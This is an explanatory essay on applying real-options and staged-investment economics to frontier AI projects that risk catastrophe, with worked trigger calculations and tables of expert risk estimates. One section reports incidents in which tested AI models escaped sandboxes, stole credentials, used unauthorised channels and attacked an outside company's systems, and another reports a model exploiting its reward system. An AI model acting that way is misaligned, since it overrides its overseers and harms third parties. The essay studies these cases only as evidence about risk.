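# Staging Compute and Safety Investment When AI Projects May Cause Catastrophe

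## What is being decided, and what could be lost

A frontier AI project is an attempt to build an artificial intelligence model more capable than any in existence. It needs compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models), and its backers commit large sums before anyone knows what the finished model will be able to do. The worst outcome of most such investments is losing the money, but an AI project might also cause a far larger loss. That possibility affects how much its backers should spend on compute and on safety, in what order, and across how many projects.

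### The commitments and who makes them

The developer, the company that builds the model, first orders compute by buying or renting chips and signing contracts for buildings and power. It then trains the model, which can use the chips for months. Next, it tests what the model can do and how it may misbehave. Finally, it releases the model to customers, whose payments help finance the next order of compute. In practice, these steps overlap because developers test models during training and use them inside the company before release.

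These commitments differ in how much of the money can be recovered. A sunk cost is one that the payer cannot recover. The electricity and salaries that go into a training run are sunk as soon as the run has used them. Chips are only partly sunk, because their owner can resell them, rent them out or put them to other work, usually for less as newer chips arrive. A cost that is already sunk should not affect the next decision, but the prospect of sinking one is a reason to hesitate, because keeping a choice open has value in itself, called option value. Adjustment costs, the added expense of scaling up capacity quickly, are a reason not to wait. *GATE* (2025), a simulation by the research institute Epoch AI of how AI investment feeds into economic growth, includes these costs, which make a sudden expansion of compute more expensive than a gradual one.

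A developer can still choose how to use its chips after buying them. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes three uses: running existing models for paying customers (inference), capability research, which makes models more capable, and safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm. Safety research includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and testing. All three uses compete for the same chips. In Gan's scenario, an unregulated developer gives half its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Those shares are assumptions, but they show how much room a developer has to change course after the chips arrive.

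The developer controls that division, the order of the steps and the release date. An investor decides how much money to provide, when and on what conditions, but does not directly control how the chips are used. Limited liability, the rule that owners can lose no more than they invested, also affects what an investor has reason to worry about. A philanthropist can fund safety research that no customer would buy, whether at a developer or elsewhere, but cannot stop a training run.

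A government can impose rules on AI developers, but Gan's comparison of possible rules shows that how well it can enforce them depends on what it can observe. To enforce a minimum share for safety research, a regulator has to see how developers classify their compute. To enforce a pause on all research, it has to know that no compute is training or improving models. A cap on the danger itself would need outside assessors to estimate that danger every month. Governments have already used blunter tools. On 12 June 2026, the United States suspended access by foreign nationals to Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Both models had already been released. Shortly before the suspension, the median expert on the institute's panel gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union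 would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030.

### What makes a loss catastrophic

Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on a model that is no better than its rivals' models, and customers ignore it. Investors who accepted the gamble lose most of the money, but the developer can use the chips for another job the following week. Companies survive failures like this, and competitors learn from the mistakes.

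A catastrophic loss is irreversible, far larger than the sum invested, and borne mostly by people outside the project. Gan's example, an irreversible loss of human control over AI, has all three features. Other definitions are looser. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, classifies outcomes such as more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss as catastrophic. This includes reversible losses, since an economy can earn back $100 billion.

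Imposing the loss on outsiders raises a problem of incentives as well as justice. Economists call an effect on people outside a transaction an externality. *GATE* has an optional setting for positive externalities, in which developers invest too little because they cannot capture all the benefit their AI research brings to others. Catastrophic risk is a negative externality, which pushes developers towards investing too much. A project can have both, and we cannot tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

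### Small probabilities and very large losses

The usual way to compare gambles is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For a project with profit B if all goes well and a probability p of a catastrophic loss L, the expected value is (1 − p)B − pL. When p is small, this is close to B − pL, so the project breaks even when p is about B/L.

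L can be enormous. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of around $10 million that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of national output per head. If the catastrophe killed everyone in the United States, about 340 million people, L would be $3.4 quadrillion. A project with a profit of $50 billion would then break even at a catastrophe probability of about one in 68,000. Any higher probability would make the expected value negative, even without counting deaths in other countries.

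The owners' accounts look quite different. If they have put in $10 billion and can lose no more than that, a one in 68,000 chance of losing it costs them about $150,000 in expectation. (They would of course suffer from the catastrophe as people. It just doesn't appear on the balance sheet.)

There are good reasons to distrust the large number. The $10 million figure reflects what people will give up to avoid small individual risks, and it may not hold for the death of a whole population. Counting only profit also understates the benefits. If advanced AI prevented deaths on a large scale, valuing those lives the same way would add similarly large sums. Finally, nobody can measure p, and a tenfold error in it makes the expected loss ten times too big or too small. Even so, a decider cannot drop a catastrophic outcome from the calculation merely because it is improbable.

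### Counting danger by the month

Gan uses the hazard, as economists do for environmental catastrophes, because a single probability for a whole project is awkward to work with when the question is about timing. The hazard is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

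A hazard of 1 percent a month, held for a year, adds up to 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is below 12 percent because the later months pose a danger only if the earlier ones have passed safely. The gap between the cumulative hazard and the probability widens as the hazard grows. In a worked example of AI development at full speed, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance of losing control within 18 months at 75 percent. That is a cumulative hazard of 1.386, or an average of nearly 8 percent a month. Halving the hazard in every month would lower the probability from 75 percent to 50, whereas in the 1 percent case it would lower it from 11 percent to just under 6. A safety measure that always cuts the hazard by the same fraction therefore reduces the probability by different amounts, depending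 on how dangerous the project was to begin with.

Gan also separates two sources of hazard, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One is state risk, the danger that builds up with each month spent at a given level of capability. A model used daily for two years has twice as long to do something its developers did not intend as a model used daily for one.

Step risk is the danger that comes with each gain in capability. Training a stronger model, with properties nobody yet knows, carries this danger whether the step takes a month or a year.

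### Harm from a model under test

In July 2026, OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computer systems, did harm outside the company. OpenAI was testing several models under reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI, the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered the systems of third parties, against the goals of their assigned tasks. The main cause was an internal research model. METR, an institute that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents (running copies of a model that act on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, over six days, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's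 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* describes similar behaviour in Anthropic's own controlled experiment that summer. A model had been trained where it could exploit flaws in its reward system. To finish its task, it broke out of a simulated sandbox (a sealed test environment), stole credentials and attacked infrastructure.

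Neither event was a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face did harm outsiders, but it did not cause an irreversible loss larger than the money in the project. We also can't infer much from it about whether a far worse accident is likely. It does show that, besides costing money, testing for danger before release can cause unintended harm without the developer noticing at the time.

### What experts believe

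There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so every estimate of the risk is a judgment. The longest series of estimates comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), drew answers from 2,778 researchers. One question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). When AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, the median was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of results published in September 2026. About one in ten of the invited researchers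 replied, and the survey's organisers think it probably underrepresents staff at frontier developers.

Individual estimates span nearly the whole scale, and those below are for different outcomes, dates and conditions. The lowest and highest are from a list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, was speaking for himself, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports the figure from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, along with its condition.

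| Who, and when | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, in a 2025 list | "Doom", with no common definition | None given | Under 0.01% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, May–June 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2030 / by 2100 | Median 0.08% / 2% |
| Same panel, if AI progress is rapid | Same | By 2030 / by 2100 | Median 1% / 10% |
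| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None given | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Marcus Williams, September 2026 | Extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70% |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | 18 months at full speed | 75% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, in a 2025 list | "Doom", with no common definition | None given | 99.9% |

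Converting the dated estimates into average monthly hazards adjusts for the different lengths of time they cover. The Forecasting Research Institute's rapid-progress figure for 2030 comes to about 0.02 percent a month, Hubinger's to at least 0.09 percent, Williams's to 3.3 percent and the AI Futures Project's to 7.7 percent. The highest is several hundred times the lowest. Some of the gap exists because the estimates are for different events. The averages also don't show how the hazard changes over time. Hubinger calls the risk from today's models low, so his hazard must rise later.

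Risk estimates depend heavily on the threshold for catastrophe and on who is asked. The late-2025 study of 272 experts set the threshold at 1 million deaths, about 800 times lower than a tenth of humanity. Respondents judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed, and that five of them would exceed 10 percent even with practical countermeasures in place. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, asked nearly the same question as the researchers surveyed in 2023, gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference to who chooses to attend.

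Pooling the answers is a further choice. For an expected-value calculation the mean is the natural summary, since it gives weight to the minority with very high estimates, and in the 2024 survey it is nearly twice the median. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, called 10 percent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" in September 2026, and added that nobody knows how to estimate it, as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. Both halves of that remark deserve to be taken seriously. The estimates are too high for a funder to ignore and too scattered to yield a budget by multiplication, so the decision has to proceed through narrower questions:

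1. When is it worth waiting before making an investment that nobody can reverse?
2. How should a developer split a project into stages, and what test should stand between them?
3. When does delay lower the risk of catastrophe, and when does it raise it?
4. How should a developer divide its compute between capability research, safety research and customers?
5. How much should everyone together spend on safety, and when should outside funders spend their share?
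6. What does a rival do to the case for waiting?
7. Does spreading money across several projects reduce the risk?
8. Which of these choices do the financing and the contracts reward?
9. How far do the evidence and the models support an answer to any of them?

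## The value of waiting before an irreversible investment

An expected-value calculation that only compares investing now with doing nothing is incomplete for a developer that could also invest next year, when it will know more. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, working paper 1982, journal article 1986) uses the example of a canal through Everglades National Park. Building the canal would permanently damage the park's ecology, but a government that waits can still build it later. Because only the decision to wait is reversible, the canal's benefits should exceed its costs, including the damage to the park, by some margin before the government builds it.

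### Keeping the choice open

Economists first worked out the value of waiting for decisions about developing wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry (1974) argued that planners who ignore the chance to learn will develop too readily. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version of the model. An owner can develop a tract of land in the first period, in the second, or not at all. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the owner learns what the land is worth developed (A) and wild (B).

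An owner who has waited can choose the better use after learning A and B, so she expects to get E[max(A, B)], the average of whichever turns out larger. If she had to choose the later use in advance, she would expect only max(E[A], E[B]), the larger of the two averages. The first amount is never smaller than the second, and the difference is the quasi-option value, which is what the information is worth to an owner who has kept the land undeveloped. An owner who has already developed expects E[A] whether or not she learns anything, because she can no longer change the use. These results hold even if the owner is not averse to risk.

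In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) applies the same reasoning to a company. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will go to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now has a net present value (income minus cost, both in today's money) of $300. If the company waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the net present value is $386. Waiting is worth $86 more, even though building now would be profitable on average.

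We can trace the $86 to its sources. By waiting, the company misses $100 of income but saves about $73 by paying the $800 a year later, so the delay costs it about $27. In return it avoids an even chance of owning a $550 factory that cost $800. That mistake of $250, halved for the odds and discounted by a year, comes to about $114. Taking away the $27 leaves $86, allowing for rounding. The $114 is the quasi-option value, and the $86 is what remains of it after paying for the delay. (Fisher argues that the environmental and financial versions of option value are formally equivalent. The logic is the same, but in this example the two figures differ by the cost of the delay.)

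A company in this position holds a real option, the right but not the obligation to make, expand, delay or abandon a real investment. It resembles a call option, a contract that gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Investing uses up the option, so Pindyck counts the option's value as part of the cost. The factory then costs $800 plus $386, or $1,186, more than the $1,100 it is worth. If the choice were now or never, there would be no option to lose and the company should build. It should also build at once if the factory cost less than $642, because the income lost by waiting would then outweigh the risk of a mistake.

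### How far above cost the value should be

Real projects don't settle down after a year. McDonald and Siegel let a project's value V move all the time, by random amounts in proportion to its size:

dV = αV dt + σV dz

Here α is the average growth rate, σ is the volatility (roughly, the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes) and dz is a random shock. At any date, the company can pay a fixed cost I and receive V. Its best plan is to wait until V first reaches some level C, then invest. A higher C brings a larger profit but takes longer to reach, possibly decades. A dollar that arrives when V first reaches C is worth (V/C)^b dollars today, where b is greater than 1, so the plan is worth (C − I)(V/C)^b.

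Suppose b is 2 and the project is currently worth exactly its cost, 100. Planning to invest at 150 is worth 50 × (100/150)², or about 22. Planning to invest at 200 is worth 100 × (100/200)², or 25, and at 250 the figure falls back to 24. The best plan is to invest at 200. Repeating the calculation for any b gives the investment trigger, the value at which waiting should stop:

V* = I × b/(b − 1)

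Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* made this approach standard. The number b depends on the volatility, the interest rate r and the payout rate δ, which is the yearly income from a finished project as a share of its value. A company that is still waiting misses that income. Pindyck gives the formula:

b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}

When the interest and payout rates are both 4 percent, a volatility of 20 percent gives a b of 2 and a trigger of twice the cost. Raising the volatility to 40 percent lowers b to about 1.37 and raises the trigger to about 3.7 times the cost. The table shows the formula's results for other payout rates, with the interest rate kept at 4 percent.

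| Volatility | Trigger at a 4% payout rate | At 8% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.42 × cost | 1.11 × cost | 1.03 × cost |
| 20% | 2.00 × cost | 1.39 × cost | 1.12 × cost |
| 40% | 3.73 × cost | 2.28 × cost | 1.46 × cost |

The payout rate matters as much as the volatility. If customers would pay for an AI model today but competitors will match it within a year or two, the model has a high payout rate because much of its value comes early. Its developer has much less reason to wait than the owner of a project that will earn the same sum over thirty years.

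The effect of interest rates depends on what else changes. If the payout rate stays the same, a higher interest rate raises the trigger, because postponing the cost saves more. McDonald and Siegel instead hold the growth rate fixed, in which case a higher interest rate lowers the trigger.

Pindyck illustrates the theory with the oil industry in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell but uncertainty about future prices rose. Oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them, in effect buying options and holding them. The episode fits the theory, though other explanations are possible, and it doesn't show what margin a frontier AI project needs. A single training run has no market price from which to estimate volatility. Pindyck also warns that if no traded asset moves with a project's value, financial theory doesn't supply the correct discount rate, so the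 analyst has to choose one.

### Adding a catastrophe

Suppose that investing also brings a probability p of a catastrophe, which destroys the project and does further damage D. The expected gain from investing when the project is worth V is then (1 − p)V − I − pD. The same method gives a new trigger:

V* = b/(b − 1) × (I + pD)/(1 − p)

With b = 2, a cost of $100 billion, a 2 percent probability of catastrophe and damage of $1,000 billion, the project breaks even in expected value at about $122 billion, but the trigger is about $245 billion. Between those figures, the project has a positive expected value but is still worth delaying.

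A developer that ignores D, but accounts for the loss of its own project in a catastrophe, uses a trigger of about $204 billion. It invests too early, although in this example the project is still worth more than its total cost to society. If D exceeds $5,000 billion, a developer that waits for its own trigger will invest in a project whose expected value to society is negative.

The earlier figure of $3.4 quadrillion for the deaths of all Americans raises the trigger to about $139 trillion. No company's profits could reach that, so the comparison is fair only if V also includes the value of the lives the project might save.

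The formula treats p as a constant. Under this assumption, the project is as dangerous after ten years of waiting as it was at the start, and nobody has learned anything about the danger. The risk of catastrophe therefore has the same effect as a higher project cost. People may also learn more about p over time, which is a separate reason to wait.

### Why only bad news matters

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, asked which kinds of news make waiting worthwhile. His rule is to invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that news will reveal the investment as a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. The rule doesn't depend on possible good news, and Bernanke called this the "bad news principle" in the version published in 1983.

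Volatility raises the trigger because it makes bad outcomes worse. It also makes good outcomes better, which adds to the project's value but gives no reason to wait. In Pindyck's factory example, if the good price were $250 instead of $150, building now would be worth $800 and waiting would be worth $886. The advantage of waiting would still be $86, because a company that builds now would also get the high price. If instead the bad price were $20 rather than $50, building now would be worth only $150, while waiting would still be worth $386. The advantage of waiting would rise to $236.

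*More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) shows that the principle also holds when profits rise and fall over many periods. Changing the profits above the trigger changes the project's value but not the trigger. If his model applied to AI developers, a tax on only their highest profits would make their projects less valuable without changing when they should invest.

The principle also applies to news about danger. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and would be worth $130 billion, and D is again $1,000 billion. The probability of catastrophe is either zero or 4 percent, with equal odds, and the developer will find out which in a year. Investing now has an expected value of $7.4 billion. If the developer waits, it will invest only if the project proves safe, for a gain of $30 billion. At an interest rate of 4 percent, waiting is worth $14.4 billion today, nearly twice as much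 as investing now.

If the project would be worth $200 billion, the developer should go ahead even at a 4 percent probability of catastrophe, so the news could not change its decision and waiting for it would be pointless. A developer that ignores D is in the same position at $130 billion, because it would expect a profit even after the worst news about safety. Leaving out the harm to other people makes a project look cheaper and also removes the developer's reason to find out how dangerous the project is.

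Bernanke distinguishes what an investor already knows, what it can learn by waiting and what it will learn only after investing. Only the second kind of information gives waiting an option value. If a developer is very unsure whether a model will be dangerous, but expects to be just as unsure in two years, the uncertainty is no reason to wait that long.

How much a developer can learn also depends on how much evidence it already has. In Bernanke's illustration, an investor has an urn of white and black marbles, and the share of white marbles is the investor's estimate of the probability that things will go well. Each good result adds a white marble, and each bad result adds a black one. With one marble of each colour, a single bad result lowers the estimate from 50 percent to 33 percent. With a hundred of each, the same result lowers it only to 49.8 percent. Early evidence about an unfamiliar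 technology can therefore justify a pause that the same evidence would not justify later.

### What waiting gives up

Delay also causes irreversible losses. A developer can't recover the revenue it missed while waiting, and it may never win back the customers it lost to a rival. If the delayed AI model would have helped doctors cure a disease, people will die whom an earlier cure would have saved.

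Environmental economists met the same problem in climate policy. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes two opposing reasons for caution. Society may want to emit less today in case the damage proves permanent, but it may also want to spend less on pollution control because it can't recover the money if the equipment turns out to be unnecessary. Since both mistakes are irreversible, irreversibility alone doesn't determine which one to guard against. Pindyck (2000), in *Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy*, studies how such irreversibilities affect when a government should act.

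The payout rate in the trigger formula should include the benefits lost through delay. Suppose a developer counts only revenue, at 4 percent of the project's value a year, and including benefits to the public raises the payout rate to 8 percent without changing V. At a volatility of 20 percent, the trigger with D included falls from $245 billion to about $170 billion, which is below the $204 billion trigger for a developer that ignores both D and the public benefits. A developer that considers only its own costs and revenue may therefore invest too early or too late.

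A year's delay usually loses about a year of benefits, while a catastrophe can lose every later year as well. At an interest rate of 4 percent, a steady benefit that lasts forever loses roughly 4 percent of its present value if it starts a year late. If lost benefits were all that mattered, waiting a year would make sense only if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by about 4 percentage points or more. Damage to existing people and property lowers that threshold, and a large D lowers it a great deal. If a developer would permanently lose a market by waiting a year, it loses far more than 4 percent, but its customers may lose very little because they can buy from the rival.

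### When the prospect of learning should slow investment

A developer that expects to learn more has more reason to wait if it must invest everything or nothing, if it cannot change the investment later, and if the information will arrive whether or not it invests. Better information then makes waiting more valuable but does not help a developer that has already invested. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives similar conditions for quasi-option value, which requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

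The rule is less reliable when a developer can choose how much to invest, as it usually can. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, finds that some standard conclusions need changing when there are many possible levels of development. Bernanke still gets the usual result, that a less certain investor should buy less now, in a model where the investor can add to its holdings but never reduce them. The result can reverse if investing now makes it easier to act on good news later.

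Larry Epstein gave a general condition in 1980, based on how the benefit of investing a little more today varies with what people later come to believe. Expecting better information is a reason to invest less now if strong news in either direction lowers that benefit on average, and a reason to invest more if such news raises the benefit on average. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed in 2000 that the decision-maker's attitude to risk can also affect whether the prospect of better information favors investing less or more.

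Both cases can arise within one AI project. Suppose that a developer will learn next year whether a new training method is safe. If it starts a large training run today, it cannot use the answer, so the prospect of learning is a reason to hold back. But if the answer is yes, it will want a large data centre quickly, and building one in a hurry is expensive. The prospect of learning may then be a reason to secure land and power now while leaving the run until later. (This only works if the developer can bear to leave an expensive site unused when the answer is no.)

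In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build the capacity to regulate AI before they know which rules they will need. Hiring experts and gaining the legal power to collect information takes a long time, so a government that waits until it knows which rules it needs may have no time left to act. They favour funding this capacity while avoiding heavy regulation in the short term. If they are right about how long the preparation takes, uncertainty is a reason for governments to fund it sooner, even where the same uncertainty is a reason for developers to delay building.

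### Applying the theory to advanced AI

Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, apply real options to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is not limited to narrow tasks. AI has progressed in bursts, with periods of excitement followed by falling investment, so they replace the standard model's smooth fluctuations with sudden jumps. A breakthrough raises the profit a company could earn by launching its AGI, and a backlash lowers it. The jumps continue after launch as new uses appear or governments impose restrictions.

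The company spends a constant amount C per year on research and must decide when to launch. After T years, its total spending with interest at rate r is I(T) = C(e^(rT) − 1)/r. It launches when the available profit reaches a threshold equal to the product of β/(β − 1), I(T), and a discount rate adjusted for later jumps. Here β corresponds to b in the earlier formula. At an interest rate of 4 percent, the threshold after twenty years of research is about two and a half times the threshold after ten.

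This makes the launch depend on money the company has already spent, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that sunk costs should not affect later decisions. The threshold makes more sense as part of a plan drawn up before the research begins, when none of the cost is sunk.

The expected time to launch is finite only if the average jump is upwards. If breakthroughs and backlashes were equally likely but backlashes were larger on average, the expected wait would be infinite. More frequent jumps can bring the launch forward or push it back, depending on whether breakthroughs outweigh backlashes. Gries and Naudé conclude that AGI will probably take too much time and money for most private companies, leaving it to governments and a few very large firms. They base this on a general argument about cost and uncertainty and don't estimate the size or frequency of the jumps from data.

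They warn that the company launches sooner when the opportunities after launch improve, perhaps with a prototype that still has safety problems. But the model has no equivalent of D. Every payoff is a profit, so a launch that hurt people would matter to the company only if it reduced sales or led to regulation.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of real options theory when applied to AGI. The standard models cap the loss from a failed investment at its sunk cost. The widget company, for example, cannot lose more than the $800 it paid for its factory. Adding pD to the trigger removes the cap, but only for a decision-maker who counts harm to other people. Limited liability gives a company's owners a reason to leave that harm out of the calculation.

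Gries and Naudé also consider only one company, as Tan points out. McDonald and Siegel offer a simple way to include competitors. Suppose that each year there is a 10 percent chance that a competitor's product makes the project worthless to a company that is still waiting. Adding this 10 percent to the discount rate, with no expected growth in V and the other numbers as before, lowers the trigger from 2 times the cost to about 1.46. This method leaves out how real rivals respond to what the company does. Tan argues that the fear of losing to a rival can remove the value of waiting altogether, partly because a catastrophe caused by the rival would also hit the company that waited.

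The assumption that information arrives by itself may be the one that fits AI worst. The widget company learns next year's price without doing anything, and an oil company can watch the market before it drills. Some evidence about AI arrives this way, as other developers release models and outside researchers publish results. But a developer cannot learn how a model that nobody has trained will behave just by waiting, and existing models can remain dangerous in the meantime. To learn much about the next model, the developer may have to spend money on tests or build part of it.

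## Splitting a project into stages with a test between them

A developer that can learn about a new model only by building part of it can build a small version, test it, and then decide whether to pay for the full one. Paying for the small version buys information and the right to enter the next stage, much as an oil company's lease buys the right to drill. The point between two stages is called a stage gate if the project must pass a stated test to continue.

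### Learning by building

Whether to start or wait depends on where the information comes from. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck 1992; journal version 1993) distinguishes two reasons a company may not know what a project will cost. Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material the work will take, and only doing the work resolves it. Input cost uncertainty is about wages, prices and regulations, which change regardless of whether the company is building.

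Technical uncertainty can justify starting a project that looks unprofitable. In Pindyck's example, a first phase costs $1 and has an even chance of finishing the project. Otherwise, the project needs a second phase costing $4. The finished project is worth $2.80. The expected cost is $3, so a company that had to commit to both phases would refuse. A company that can stop after the first phase pays $1 for an even chance of $2.80, for an expected profit of $0.40.

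Input cost uncertainty works the other way. It is a reason to wait, like the uncertain widget price in Pindyck's factory example.

AI developers face both kinds, because they can learn next year's chip prices by waiting, but they can't learn how a model will behave until they train it. Pindyck also mentions projects whose owners can pay for an engineering study before deciding whether to build. A safety test on a pilot model is such a study, except that the developer has to build the pilot first.

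### When to pay for the next stage

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out a rule for projects with many stages. The project pays nothing until it is complete. Each stage costs money that nobody can recover, and each reveals something about the final benefit. The funder can stop at any time. Under their assumptions, the funder should continue as long as

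C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where C is the expected cost of all the remaining stages and μ is the final benefit that the funder currently expects. Y is a normally distributed variable with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, which measures how uncertain the final benefit still is. The right-hand side is the average value of Y, counting only the cases where Y is at least μ.

The table applies the rule to a project that will cost another 100 to finish.

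| Uncertainty about the final benefit (σ) | Lowest expected benefit at which to continue |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 100 |
| 50 | 79 |
| 100 | 30 |
| 125 | 0 |
| 200 | −104 |

In the last row, the funder keeps paying for a project that it expects to do harm because the next stage will provide more information about the benefit. It plans to finish the project only if its estimate of the benefit improves, and the more uncertain the benefit is, the more that estimate can improve. Roberts and Weitzman compare this to a seismic survey of an oil field. On average the field may not be worth drilling, but the survey is cheap and could show that it is.

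If the funder can choose the order of the stages, it should start with those that reveal the most per dollar. Aircraft makers test small models in wind tunnels because this answers many questions for a small fraction of the total cost. In projects like this, the funder can be lenient at first and should become stricter as completion approaches. If most of the uncertainty remains until the last steps and those steps are cheap, the funder should instead be lenient near the end, because it can then get the answer for little more money.

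That result is alarming for a project that can cause a catastrophe. In the model, great uncertainty is attractive because the funder can stop before completion if the outcome looks bad. Roberts and Weitzman write that a negative final benefit would therefore never actually occur. An AI developer can rely on stopping to avoid harm only if its tests reveal the danger in time and the early stages are harmless.

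### A project in two stages

A hypothetical project shows how much the test matters. A pilot costs 10, and scaling it up costs another 90. If the system is safe, scaling it up pays 200. There is a 10 percent chance that the system is unsafe, in which case scaling it up pays nothing and causes a loss of 1,000, including harm to outsiders. The units could be billions of dollars.

If the developer commits to both stages at once, the expected value is

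0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,000 − 100 = −20

and it should not start. Now suppose that it tests the pilot and abandons the project if the pilot fails. The test catches 80 percent of unsafe systems and never fails a safe one. There is a 90 percent chance that the system is safe and passes, which earns 200 − 90 = 110 after the pilot. There is a 2 percent chance that it is unsafe and passes anyway, which costs 1,000 + 90 = 1,090. The staged project is worth

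−10 + 0.9 × 110 − 0.02 × 1,090 = 67.2

The test raises the value by 87.2. Of this, 80 comes from avoided catastrophes and only 7.2 from avoided scaling costs. In ordinary research, the main purpose of such a test is to save later costs. Here the developer could afford a much more expensive pilot. If the pilot cost 50 and scaling up another 50, the staged project would still be worth 64. Being able to spend more on the pilot is useful because a small, cheap model may lack the dangerous abilities of a large one, so testing it may reveal little.

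A system that passes the test can still be unsafe. Of every 1,000 projects like this one, 920 would pass and 20 of those (2.2 percent) would be unsafe. At a loss of 1,000, that risk is worth taking. Even a test that caught only 19 percent of unsafe systems would make the pilot worth starting.

If the loss is 10,000, an 80 percent test is no longer good enough. The developer would have to abandon the project even after a pass, so the pilot would be a waste of 10. The test must catch about 91 percent of unsafe systems before the pilot is worth starting, and at a loss of 100,000 it must catch about 99 percent. (With a loss of 10,000 and a test that catches between 90.2 and 91.2 percent, the developer shouldn't start the pilot, but if it has already paid for one that passed, it should carry on. The 10 is then a sunk cost.)

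### False alarms and delay

Real tests also fail some safe systems. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the false alarm rate lowers the value of the invented project by 9.9, because the developer abandons safe systems that would have earned 110. Each 10-point increase in the detection rate adds 10.9 if the loss is 1,000 and 100.9 if it is 10,000, so the best test depends on the size of the loss. The table gives the project's value if the developer scales up after every pass. The developer should not start the project where that value is negative.

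| Test | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, no false alarms | 67.2 | −112.8 |
| Catches 80%, fails 20% of safe systems | 47.4 | −132.6 |
| Catches 95%, fails 30% of safe systems | 53.9 | 8.9 |
| Catches 99%, fails 50% of safe systems | 38.4 | 29.4 |

With the larger loss, a test that rejects half of all safe systems is the best of the four.

False alarms also make a gate harder to enforce. With the test in the second row, 26 percent of systems fail, and more than two thirds of those are safe. A developer that counts the whole loss of 1,000 should still stop after a failure, because continuing has an expected value of −259. A developer that counts only its own money has a 69 percent chance of earning 200 by spending another 90, for an expected profit of about 48. It would scale up a system that had failed its safety test, and its managers could correctly say that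 most alarms are false. So it matters who can overrule a gate, and whether the developer settled the criterion before it saw the result.

Testing takes time as well as money. If the delay reduces a safe system's earnings from 200 to 180, the staged project is worth 49.2 instead of 67.2. If a rival takes half the market during the delay, the staged project is worth −22.8, and the developer should drop the project altogether.

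Delay matters more when danger is unlikely. Suppose the system has a 1 percent chance of being unsafe and the loss is still 1,000. Committing at once is then worth 88 and staging is worth 96.7, so a delay that reduces the payoff by more than about 4 percent removes the advantage of testing, though a larger loss would restore it.

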